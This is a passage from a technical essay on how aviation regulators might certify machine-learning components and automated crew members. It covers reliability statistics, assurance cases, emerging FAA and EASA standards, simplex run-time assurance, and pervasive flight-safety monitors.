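To use that record, an analyst needs to know how likely the various values of p_F|f were before the flying began, but nobody can justify such a distribution to a regulator. Rushby credits Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood and Zhao at City University in London with a solution, a conservative Bayesian method that uses the least favourable distribution mathematically possible. If p_nf is right, the real prospects are then at least as good as the prediction, whatever the true distribution is.

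The worst case is a fault rare enough to cause no failure during the tests but common enough to cause one later. With p_nf = 0.9 and 100,000 failure-free hours, the worst fault for the next 900,000 hours is one that causes a failure about every 380,000 hours. Such a fault would have had a 77% chance of causing no failure in the tests, and would have a 91% chance of causing one in the next 900,000 hours. Even in this case, the system as a whole has a 93% chance of running those 900,000 hours without failure. If the next period is only 100,000 hours, as long as the tests, that chance is at least 97%.

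This suggests approving the system in stages. According to Rushby, the second term stays well above zero if p_nf is above 0.9 and the failure-free hours exceed a tenth of the hours the prediction covers. Approving all 10⁹ hours at once would therefore require 10⁸ hours of flying. But a new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so the first prediction can cover a much shorter period. Fifty aircraft flying ten hours a day would accumulate about 90,000 hours in six months, and flight tests are enough to support a prediction that short. The record from those six months then supports a prediction for the next six, when more aircraft are flying. If a fault appears, the regulator can ground the fleet until the manufacturer fixes it, as happened with the Boeing 787. If the hours grow tenfold with each stage, going from 10⁵ to 10⁹ takes four stages.

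The passengers on those early flights help provide the evidence, so the initial value of p_nf matters a great deal. If the experts can justify only 0.5, the guarantee for the next 900,000 hours falls from 93% to about 60%. If they can justify no confidence at all, there is no guarantee in the worst case, however long the record. The record also covers only one version of the system, so after a substantial change somebody has to argue that the old hours still count.

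### What machine learning lacks

Engineers usually gain confidence that a program has few faults by following DO-178C, under which they trace requirements to code and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must also achieve "modified condition/decision coverage", which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program lowers the landing gear only when the lever is down and the airspeed is below a limit, one pair of tests must differ only in the lever and another only in the airspeed.

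These measures are informative for a conventional program because its behaviour is written in its code. An untested branch may contain an error, and a reviewer can read the branch and compare it with the requirement. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so a few test images may exercise nearly all of its code while barely testing the weights, on which its behaviour depends. Alves and colleagues add that assuring the hardware under DO-254, the counterpart of DO-178C, does not solve this problem.

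A deeper problem is the lack of requirements. A fault is a departure from what the system should do, and for most learned functions only a set of examples specifies that in detail. If a network misreads a runway sign unlike any in the set, reviewers have no document they can use to determine whether the fault lies in the network, the examples or the decision to use the network there. They therefore have little basis for assigning a value to p_nf.

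Testers of conventional software also assume that similar inputs will usually produce similar results, so one test can stand for many cases. Image classifiers can violate this assumption. Alves and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a single pixel, chosen by an algorithm, caused neural networks to misclassify 73.8% of the images attacked. The networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was 98.7%. These results show that a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about another that people would see as identical. They don't show how often a network would fail on ordinary images, because an algorithm searched for these errors.

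Rushby considers two approaches. The first is to trust that the network generalizes correctly from its training data and to check in flight that each new input is close to a training example. He admits that nobody really knows how to show that the data are comprehensive, and that he has no evidence yet that the check would work. The second is to leave the network unassured and add a simpler monitor, which has explicit requirements and can therefore achieve a high p_nf of its own.

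Mathematical proof may also help, and Alves and colleagues expected rapid progress in the formal analysis of neural networks. A proof that no small change to a certain image can alter its classification is stronger evidence than any number of tests around that image. But someone has to state the property to be proved, and nobody can write "recognizes every runway" as a formula about pixels. This is less of a problem for a network whose function is precisely defined, such as one that approximates a known table of numbers. The problem doesn't arise for the conservative systems that Alves and colleagues consider most plausible, because engineers would program those from written requirements.

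### Arguments that no new fact should overturn

Alves and colleagues want to use an assurance case to turn all the evidence into a value for p_nf. In their simplest example, test results and a description of how engineers chose the tests support the claim that the software is adequately tested. Version records support the claim that the tested software is the software on the aircraft. Together, these claims support the conclusion that the software on the aircraft is correct.

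They only require evidence for a claim to pass a set threshold, but they require the reasoning from claims to a higher claim to be deductively valid, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true too. This is stricter than most approaches to assurance cases, which accept reasoning that makes the conclusion very likely.

The thresholds have to be high because the doubts about individual claims accumulate. Alves and colleagues assume that the claims are independent. On that assumption, if a case rests on 50 claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 50 are true is only about 61%. For that chance to reach 90%, each claim needs about a 99.8% chance of being true.

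The argument as a whole must also be "indefeasible", meaning that its makers are so sure they have considered every hazard to the system and every flaw in the argument that no new information would change their conclusion. In the simple example, discovering that mechanics had installed an older version of the software would defeat the argument, so the case must rule out this possibility before anyone relies on it.

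Conventional aircraft systems come close to this standard because regulators and designers keep them predictable. The control laws that move an aircraft's control surfaces have to suit both slow flight in dense air and fast flight in thin air. A single adaptive law could adjust itself to both, but designers instead use as many as 30 fixed laws, each certified separately, with complicated rules for switching between them. They have reason to be cautious about adaptive control, which Alves and colleagues note was implicated in the crash that killed a pilot of NASA's X-15 rocket plane. The adaptive control was not at fault on its own, but it behaved badly after one control surface lost 80% of its effect.

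An automated crew member would have to work with people and in situations that nobody can fully predict. Alves and colleagues still require indefeasibility, meaning confidence that nothing has been overlooked, rather than relying on massive testing or something like a pilot's licence. They argue that applicants and certifiers who have not tried to think of everything that could go wrong have failed in their duty. They also point out that massive testing needs a starting value of p_nf, which they suggest can come only from evidence and argument. When strong guarantees are impossible, as when an aircraft loses its airspeed data, they would accept weaker evidence for individual claims but would still require indefeasibility.

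One objection is that nobody can meet this standard, because an unknown hazard is by definition missing from the list, and people who have considered everything they can imagine may have limited imaginations. Alves and colleagues accept that unpredictable environments may contain such "unknown unknowns". They suggest adding a claim to the assurance case that covers all remaining hazards, with no evidence to support it. They call the result "ugly" and say that it "fakes" indefeasibility, but they prefer it to leaving the gap hidden. They say it would be better still to improve the system or the argument until no unknowns remain.

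Much of the objection still stands after this reply. Nobody could verify that no unknowns remain, so indefeasibility becomes a standard for how hard people must search and how openly they must report what is missing. This is still useful, because it gives critics something definite to attack. But the statistics also depend on the chance that an unknown hazard defeats the argument, and there is no evidence from which to decide whether that chance is one in five or one in a thousand. If it is one in five, the argument cannot support a p_nf above 0.8. The staged method needs a p_nf of about 0.9 to start, so for an automated crew member in an unpredictable environment it may rest on a number that experts have largely guessed.

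### Standards for certifying machine learning in 2026

Regulators and industry agree that the existing standards do not cover machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by SAE International, which writes many of aviation's technical standards, examines why the existing standards are unreliable for machine learning. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The replacement standards are still incomplete as of October 2026.

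The FAA has a plan for assuring the safety of AI in aviation but no detailed method. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) describes the agency's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which sets out principles for bringing the technology into aviation. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the agency warns that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety. Adaptation would also undermine staged approval, because hours flown before a system changed itself are evidence about the earlier version.

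Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early, and to be directly involved in such projects. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report in the US government's transport library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these techniques with confidence. It was published in June 2026, but the work behind it ended in September 2024.

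EASA has gone further towards binding rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb reported that the agency was moving towards these more specific requirements.

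In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledges that a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements. It therefore also wants evidence of how developers selected and labelled the data, and of whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will work. Developers would also have to show that the model generalizes to new inputs and withstands disturbed ones, and they would have to monitor its performance in service. This evidence partly replaces the missing requirements. It is unclear whether it could justify a p_nf of 0.9 for a critical function, and EASA does not claim that it could.

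EASA sorts applications by how much the human does. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it cooperates with a person and acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. An automated crew member would be at Level 2 beside an alert pilot, but at Level 3 as soon as that pilot fell unconscious. EASA's terms of reference base the current rulemaking on guidance for Levels 1 and 2. The agency did not publish draft guidance exploring Level 3 until June 2026, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). That draft also explores reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The proposed rules are therefore based on guidance that does not cover an incapacitated pilot, the situation in which an automated crew member would matter most.

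The most detailed technical standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, comes from a committee that SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up in 2019. The committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) report about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026.

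The first edition will cover only systems that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. It leaves out human factors and information security, which other groups in the committee are studying. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second edition, and EUROCAE does not expect even the preparatory analysis until June 2027.

The first edition also stops at design assurance level C. These levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level C is for software whose failure would be "major", such as by significantly increasing the crew's workload. American guidance limits major failures to about one in 10⁵ flight hours. That limit applies to equipment failures rather than software errors, but it is also about the lowest rate that 10⁵ hours of testing can begin to check. The committee's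 slides describe safety in machine learning as performance against thresholds, which is much easier to defend at level C than at level A.

Even after the standard is published, manufacturers will not be able to use it to certify a learned component as an aircraft's only protection against a catastrophe. They could still use one in a critical system if an independent component, assured to a higher level, protected the aircraft from the learned component's errors.

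## Monitors that check one function and switch to a backup

Such protection usually takes the form of a runtime monitor, a separate system that checks during operation whether a stated property holds, and raises an alarm or triggers another action if it does not. Alves and colleagues point out that a monitor only has to read sensors and internal variables and work out, at regular intervals, whether a condition is true. For example, a program does not need to be able to fly an aircraft to check that it is at least 1,000 feet above the terrain. Engineers can justify high confidence in such a program because it is so simple.

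### Alarms without a backup

In a monitored architecture, one channel performs the function and the monitor only raises an alarm. Satellite navigation already works this way. A GPS receiver calculates its position from its estimated distances to at least four satellites. If it receives signals from more than four, it can check whether the distances are consistent. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations (Brat and Pai, 2023), describes how algorithms use this redundancy to detect a faulty signal, sometimes isolate it, and raise an alert.

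A monitor can fail by omission, when it misses a real problem, or by commission, when it raises a false alarm. False alarms can also be dangerous, because the crew may switch off working equipment. A lone pilot may be unable to respond even to a correct alarm, so an alarm alone protects the aircraft only against problems that can wait until the pilot is able to respond.

### Switching to an assured backup

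The simplex architecture adds a second channel that can take over. The primary channel, such as a control law that adapts itself in flight, performs better than the backup, but engineers cannot assure its safety. They can show that the backup is safe as long as the aircraft stays within a certain region of speeds, heights and attitudes. The primary normally flies the aircraft, and the monitor switches to the backup when the aircraft gets close to the edge of that region. Control may return to the primary once the aircraft is well inside the region again.

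In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name Simplex to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and credit Lui Sha with the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first wanted the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while they were running. They have since applied it to deep learning and reinforcement learning. It is attractive for certification because the safety argument can rest on the monitor and the backup, with little or no reliance on the primary controller.

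The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to recover. Suppose that an aircraft must stay above a certain height and is descending at 50 feet per second. If the monitor takes one second to detect the problem and the switch takes half a second, the aircraft loses 75 feet before the backup has control. If the backup then slows the descent at 8 feet per second squared, about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, the aircraft loses another

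*v*²/(2*a*) = 50²/(2 × 8) ≈ 156 feet

before it levels off. The monitor must therefore act at least 231 feet above the limit. At 100 feet per second, the corresponding figure is 775 feet, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A fixed threshold of 775 feet would be safe in both cases, but it would interrupt gentle descents long before there was any danger. A threshold that varies with the rate of descent avoids this, but the monitor has to recalculate it continually from measurements that contain errors, so designers need to add a margin.

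### How much reliability a monitor adds

Multiplying the failure rates of a channel and its monitor gives the rate of undetected failures only if the two fail independently. Suppose that a landing system fails on one landing in 1,000, and that its monitor would miss a failure on one landing in 1,000. If they fail independently, there is one undetected failure in a million landings. Now suppose that both fail only in poor visibility, which affects 1% of landings, and that each fails on a tenth of those, independently of the other. Each still has an overall rate of one in 1,000, but they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all landings, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

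Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, gives the general formula, which comes from a model by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = F_A × F_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here, F_A and F_B are the overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each channel fails on a particular kind of demand. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to work, such as a landing. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be difficult for both channels. In the landing example, it accounts for 99% of the total. In practice, the covariance is hard to estimate, even when separate teams deliberately built the channels differently.

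Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around the covariance for monitors simple enough to be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. Let P_A be the probability that the operational channel fails on a demand, and P_B the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The argument then has four steps:

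1. The pair fails only if the operational channel fails and the monitor misses it.
2. A perfect monitor never misses a failure, so the pair can fail only if the monitor is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect monitor would miss a failure, so assume the worst, which is that it misses every one. The chance that the pair fails is then at most the chance that the operational channel fails and the monitor is imperfect.
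4. The monitor is either perfect or imperfect from the day engineers finish it, and this does not change from one demand to the next. Poor visibility can make the operational channel more likely to fail, but it cannot make the monitor more likely to be imperfect. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

The result is

P(pair fails) ≤ P_A × P_B

Alves and colleagues quote this result but misprint the product as P_B × P_B. They also loosely describe P_B as confidence that the monitor is nonfaulty, but P_B is the remaining doubt about that.

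That doubt has to be very small for the monitor to help much. If experts are 90% confident that a monitor has no faults, P_B is 0.1 and the monitor reduces the guaranteed failure rate only tenfold. If a learned function fails once in 10⁵ hours, counting each hour as a demand, reaching one failure in 10⁹ hours would require a P_B of 10⁻⁴, or 99.99% confidence in the monitor. That much confidence may be achievable for a few lines of code that check one number, but it would be hard to justify for anything complicated.

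The bound also applies only to missed failures. An imperfect monitor can raise a false alarm when the operational channel is working normally, so a low P_A does not reduce that risk. Even a perfect monitor checks only its stated property. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate their analysis with an incident in which an aircraft's massively redundant fuel management system failed. A monitor that checks whether the fuel computers agree could work perfectly while an engine runs out of fuel. Monitoring the quantity in the tank feeding each engine would be more useful because it is more closely related to safety.

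### Uncertainty about the two numbers

The multiplication is valid when P_A and P_B are known. In practice, an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs will not be independent, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. For example, evidence that a company does careless work is a reason to expect both a less reliable operational channel and a less trustworthy monitor.

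Suppose that an assessor thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless:

| | P_A | P_B | P_A × P_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Careless company | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Average | 0.00055 | 0.055 | 0.0000505 |

Multiplying the average P_A by the average P_B gives about 0.00003. The correct figure is the average of the products, about 0.00005, which is two-thirds higher. The independence from step 4 still holds within each row, but the assessor's uncertainty about which row applies makes A and B dependent overall.

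Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, look for cautious answers to this problem. A simple one is to replace P_A with a value the assessor is sure it does not exceed. Here that value is 0.001, and multiplying it by the average P_B gives 0.000055, slightly above the correct figure. This works however the beliefs are related, but it needs a firm upper limit on P_A, which may be hard to find for a learned function.

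### The standard for run-time assurance

Run-time assurance combines monitoring with a protective response. ASTM International, an American standards organization, first published the main aviation standard for it, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), in 2017. ASTM lists the second edition, from 2021, as the active one. The committee wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but notes that parts may also apply to aircraft with pilots.

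F3269 extends the simplex design. An input manager checks incoming data before the monitor or the backup uses them, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees or comparing one sensor with others. The designer sets outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross, and a trigger threshold inside them at which the monitor selects a backup. The gap between the threshold and the bounds must allow for every delay, from detecting the problem to completing the recovery. The designer must also prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and should prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds with the backup in control, the run-time assurance system has failed.

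The backup need not work everywhere, but the designer has to establish where it does. Let *D*_M be the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *D*_R the set in which at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft may use the unassured function only where both are available:

*D* = *D*_M ∩ *D*_R

If a monitor depends on terrain maps of Europe and the backup can land only at airports with a certain radio beacon, the aircraft may use its learned landing function only at European airports with that beacon. Situations with no safe backup fall outside *D*, and an automated crew member would need some other way to handle them.

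Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, explain that the monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level as the function they protect. Flying an airliner is a level A function, so all three would have to meet level A. The forthcoming standard for machine learning stops at level C, so none of the three could be a learned component under that standard.

The problem is much easier for the aircraft in two of their examples. In one, a learning autopilot has an assured backup, and the pilot can take over if the backup also fails. A lone airline pilot who is unconscious cannot take over. In the other, a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center flies over unpopulated areas, and its monitor terminates the flight if the drone leaves the permitted zone. Terminating the flight is not an option for an airliner carrying passengers.

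### What NASA's recommendations add

Brat and Pai largely agree with F3269 but differ on assuring the monitored function. F3269 presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring that function at design time, though it tells designers not to use the method to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai say developers must still meet their obligations to assure the function, because the whole integrated system has to be safe. Assuring the function gives some protection against hazardous interactions that the monitor was not designed to catch.

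The Littlewood–Rushby result supports them. Without evidence about how often the primary function fails, a cautious assessor has to set P_A to 1. The bound is then P_B, so the monitor would have to provide all the confidence. Some evidence about the primary, even if far too weak to certify it alone, makes the monitor's target much easier to reach.

Brat and Pai also want proof that the protection does no harm. Engineers should identify how the monitor could cause a hazard, and the conditions that make the primary fail must not disable the monitor or the backup. For example, if ice blocks the only airspeed sensor, a primary, monitor and backup that all use it will fail together. Engineers should also verify that the backup is safe from any state in which the monitor might switch to it. This is hard because the aircraft may be banked, slow and close to the ground when the backup takes over.

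They acknowledge that machine learning raises assurance problems that run-time assurance does not solve. Their recommendations cover safety, not how well the function does its job, so a monitor could keep an aircraft away from terrain while a learned planner flies it to the wrong airport. They also call for more work on complicated rules for switching modes, which could defeat both the monitor and the backup.

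### Avoiding the ground in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has fielded an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) on its F-16 fighters to prevent pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. An appendix to F3269 uses a reference version of the system as an example of run-time assurance. The pilot is the unassured function in this example, since even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

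The system uses the aircraft's position, speed, bank angle and other data to predict the path of one or more escape manoeuvres, allowing for the time the aircraft takes to respond. It compares these paths with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, an autopilot takes control and flies the escape. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain by a suitable margin. Brat and Pai describe a version that first alerts the pilot and takes over only if the pilot does not respond.

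Testing the escape path as well as the current path helps to avoid nuisance activations. A fighter flying low towards a ridge may be on a collision course for several seconds while its pilot is fully in control. A system that reacted to every collision course would interrupt often, but one that waits until escape is nearly impossible can avoid intervening for most of that time. Designers must leave enough margin for the escape to succeed despite errors in the map or measured position, but not so much that the system interferes with the pilot's mission.

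Brat and Pai cite Auto-GCAS as a success, but they do not report how many aircraft it has saved or how often it has activated unnecessarily. Their account shows that an air force will trust a monitor to take control from a pilot, but not how much risk the monitor removes. Avoiding the ground is also unusually well suited to a monitor, because the property to check is easy to state, maps record where the ground is, and a climb is nearly always a safe response for a few seconds. An automated crew member would need similar protection for decisions such as which runway to use or whether to divert, where both the property and the safe response are harder to define.

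### Following a runway centreline

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, applies run-time assurance to a neural network that helps an unmanned aircraft taxi along a runway. The aircraft moves at low speed with a camera on its right wing. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. He and Schumann tested the system in the X-Plane flight simulator, in runs of about three minutes each.

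They used two tools. SYSAI explores the system's behaviour before it operates. It builds a statistical model from completed runs and uses it to pick the next run likely to be most informative, particularly near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, which saves a great deal of simulation time. R2U2, the runtime monitor, evaluates rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and can also estimate probabilities and detect oscillations. Copilot, another NASA-backed tool, is also used to build runtime monitors.

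SYSAI found weaknesses that average performance would not have shown. The designers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m. It did well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. He and Schumann counted a run as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet from the centreline. They also simulated dirt on the lens. One network performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. A second network was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt.

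These findings became some of the monitor's 28 rules. If dirt appears in one of the critical areas, the monitor switches from the first network to the second. If neither network meets the requirements, it switches to a conventional fallback. Another rule limits operation to between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., which seems to include half an hour when performance has already begun to drop.

The rule against leaving the runway also shows a drawback of avoiding false alarms. It allows an aircraft near the right edge to point further right for up to ten seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees off the centreline would drift almost 9 metres sideways in that time, so the zone that counts as "near the edge" has to be wide enough to allow for that drift.

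A more serious problem is that this rule uses the network's own estimates of position and heading. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline when it is heading for the grass, the rule will not detect the error. The monitor uses satellite navigation to check the starting position and the speed, but He and Schumann do not treat those measurements as verified. An independent position source throughout the run would make the monitor much stronger. Their results show where each network works well, but not how often the monitor missed a failure or raised a false alarm.

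### When nobody can check the answer directly

The centreline study illustrates a general difficulty with monitoring learned perception. A monitor for a control law can compare the aircraft's speed or height with a limit, but a monitor for a vision system would have to compare the system's output with what is really in front of the camera, which is what the vision system is meant to determine.

Alves and colleagues suggest a related check that compares a vision system's output with a map. A monitor in a car can use the map and the car's GPS location to predict that a petrol station should appear on the left and a mailbox on the right, then check that the vision system reports both. An aircraft taxiing at an airport could do the same with signs and buildings. This would reveal a vision system that has stopped working or gets much of the scene wrong, but not one that detects every building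 and misses a truck on the taxiway, because the truck is not on the map.

Another approach is to compare two perception systems. *Synergistic Simplex*, a 2026 paper on autonomous vehicles and similar systems, warns that copies of a learned component can share design faults. It therefore favours different algorithms or sensor types, and lets the learned and safety components exchange information about what they perceive. Different sensors should share fewer weaknesses, but fog or heavy rain can affect several at once, so their errors can still covary.

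Despite these limits, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, makes the simplex design the last line of defence because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. Testing would supply the monitor's thresholds, as SYSAI did for the runway system, and formal verification would supply properties for the monitor to enforce.

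Some failures, however, arise when systems are combined and do not belong to any one function. In the drive-shaft failure on the Boeing 737, for example, a monitor on each air-conditioning unit could report that the unit had tripped, but not why. In January 2025, ASTM began work on a guide to such failures, which it says existing standards do not sufficiently address (ASTM, 2025).

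## Monitoring the whole flight against top-level safety goals

Alves and colleagues propose to catch such failures with pervasive monitoring. During flight, an independent monitor would track the state of the whole aircraft, its pilot and its surroundings, and check that state against an explicit set of rules about safe flight, called the safe-flight model. They would keep the usual checks on individual functions, but they see pervasive monitoring as the only feasible way to assure the automated crew member's behaviour as a whole.

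### Why monitor the flight as well as the functions

A monitor for a conventional fuel system checks it against properties that engineers derive from the system's requirements. Learned functions and plans that software works out during the flight usually have no such requirements, but the flight itself does. Regulators publish the rules of the air, and manufacturers publish the limits of each aircraft. For example, an aircraft must stay clear of terrain whether a neural network, an autopilot or a person is flying it.

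Monitoring should cover the pilots as well as the automation. According to Alves and colleagues, inadequate monitoring and challenging play a part in most of the accidents that investigators attribute to crew error. They describe a Boeing 737 crew practising a satellite-based approach in clear weather. The captain switched the autopilot to another mode without realizing it, and the aircraft began to descend too early. The first officer told him several times to stop descending, but the captain did not respond. Air traffic control alerted the crew when the aircraft was at about 1,700 feet, where the chart required 2,600. A monitor that checked only the autopilot would probably have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was the captain's, but a minimum-altitude rule applies whoever makes the mistake.

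Checking a flight is also easier than flying it. In his talk, Rushby gives the example of a car's lane-keeping system, which has to find the lane and steer along it, while its monitor only has to check that there are no obstacles and that nothing is coming towards the car. He says that pervasive monitors would "surely" have prevented three fatal crashes of partly automated cars, including one with a truck and one with a pedestrian. This is too confident, because a monitor would have had to detect the truck and the pedestrian when the car's own system did not, and he cites no test of whether one could.

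Finally, the argument holds that a monitor provides more assurance the closer its property is to the top-level claim that the flight is safe. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) supports this with the fuel incident that Rushby and Littlewood later analysed. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two of its four engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty. The tanks feeding the other two were very low, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one that the system selected could not transmit. The backup did not start because the computers never signalled that both had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

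Checking these computers against their detailed requirements would not have revealed the problem, because the requirements were faulty. Rushby argues that this is typical, because engineers test critical software so thoroughly against its low-level requirements that it nearly always meets them. The remaining problems appear in the system as a whole, as the empty tanks did.

Some requirements need rewording before a monitor can check them. A monitor can never detect a violation of "the pumps will eventually move the fuel", because the pumps might still start later. Changing the requirement to "the pumps run at least once an hour" adds a deadline that the monitor can check.

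### Certification that continues in flight

Rushby calls the wider idea "runtime certification". He suggests writing parts of an assurance case as theorems of the form

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

This means that if the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold, the system *S* meets the requirement *R*. Engineers prove the theorem before the aircraft flies, and monitors check on each flight whether the assumptions and the requirement hold. A broken assumption is not always dangerous, because that flight may not depend on it. In that case, recording it may be enough.

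Alves and colleagues apply this to the whole flight. Their top-level claim is that the system is safe as long as the flight satisfies the safe-flight model. They regard checking this in flight as relatively straightforward, so most of the assurance case would concern the model. The model has to be correct, meaning that no good flights, or acceptably few, violate it and cause false alarms. It also has to be complete, meaning that every departure from safe operation violates at least one rule and so is detected.

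### What the safe-flight model contains

The model would combine general rules of flying with rules and parameters for each aircraft type. International bodies or safety authorities could manage the general rules and base them on publications such as the FAA's handbooks. Alves and colleagues would divide the model into components that run in parallel. Shared variables would record the phase of flight, such as taxi or cruise, and any nonstandard procedure in progress, such as flying with one engine out.

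Landing gear software may need complex logic to decide when to retract the gear, but the corresponding safety rule could be very short: the gear must be up when the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or faster than 250 knots, except in an emergency.

Even this rule needs refinement. Pilots sometimes lower the gear early because the extra drag helps them lose height, but doing so above 5,000 feet would violate the rule. An aircraft flying level with its gear down could also break the rule if the ground below it drops away. The exception is also difficult to apply, because the monitor needs a way to establish that there is an emergency. A busy pilot may forget to declare one, but if the automated crew member can do so, a fault in it could switch off the rule.

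Other rules concern what should happen next. If the automated crew member is the pilot flying and asks the human to lower the gear, it should expect "three greens", the lights that show the wheels are down and locked, within a reasonable time. If they do not appear, it could repeat the request, look for a fault, lower the gear itself, abandon the landing or swap roles with the human. The same check detects both a missed request and a jammed gear, but the best response depends on which occurred.

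Some limits have to be checked before the aircraft reaches them. Alves and colleagues describe an Airbus A320 approaching Las Vegas that had to cross one waypoint at or above 20,000 feet and the next, 19 nautical miles later, at or below 19,000. The crew calculated that they needed 21 miles to get low enough for the second waypoint, but the captain corrected the descent too late and missed one of the limits. A monitor that compared only the present height with the present limit would have raised the alarm only after the aircraft had broken it. Comparing the 21 miles needed with the distance remaining would have given a warning in time to act.

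After an alarm, the automated crew member or the pilot must promptly correct the situation. Only the pilot may override the alarm. The pilot can also register a disagreement, which engineers would later use to improve the rules or the automated crew member. The rules would also need regular updates, because a monitor that still has an airline's old procedure will raise alarms about pilots who are following the new one.

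### Independence and shared sensors

The monitor can compensate for errors by the pilot and the automated crew member only if it doesn't share them. Alves and colleagues therefore want it to be physically separate from all other functions, to differ from them in design and to fail independently of them. They expect its design to differ largely because it is built around a model of safe flight.

This would be less true if the automated crew member used the same model as the monitor. Alves and colleagues mention proposals for software that uses the rules of flight to plan its actions while airborne. If both the planner and the monitor took a wrong minimum altitude from the same file, the planner would fly too low and the monitor would raise no alarm. The two would need separately developed rules, or at least separate checks on the rules they share.

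Sensors are harder to separate. Alves and colleagues accept that the monitor may share sensors with the automated crew member if it interprets the data differently, and Rushby's talk tentatively suggests the same arrangement. This protects against errors of interpretation, but not against a sensor that gives both systems false data.

In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data from a unit that measures the aircraft's motion and the surrounding air. Two of the unit's accelerometers were faulty when it restarted, but the restart software assumed that no more than one would be. Rushby notes that detecting a faulty component directly is not always feasible, so a monitor could not have checked this assumption. A pervasive monitor that relied on the same unit would have been checking random numbers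 against the rules. It would have needed a second source of data to detect the problem, and a way to tell which source was wrong.

Getting all the data to the monitor may also be expensive. Alves and colleagues assume that a large airliner already has reliable enough networks to supply the monitor, although smaller aircraft may not. But elsewhere they expect the automated crew member to need access to nearly every digital resource on the aircraft. They estimate that matching the capacity and dependability of one existing high-integrity data link would take 24 switches of AFDX, a form of Ethernet for aircraft, and that even this would not carry all the signals needed. The monitor's network needs would be smaller because it sends few commands, but it has to observe much the same systems.

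### Knowing what situation the aircraft is in

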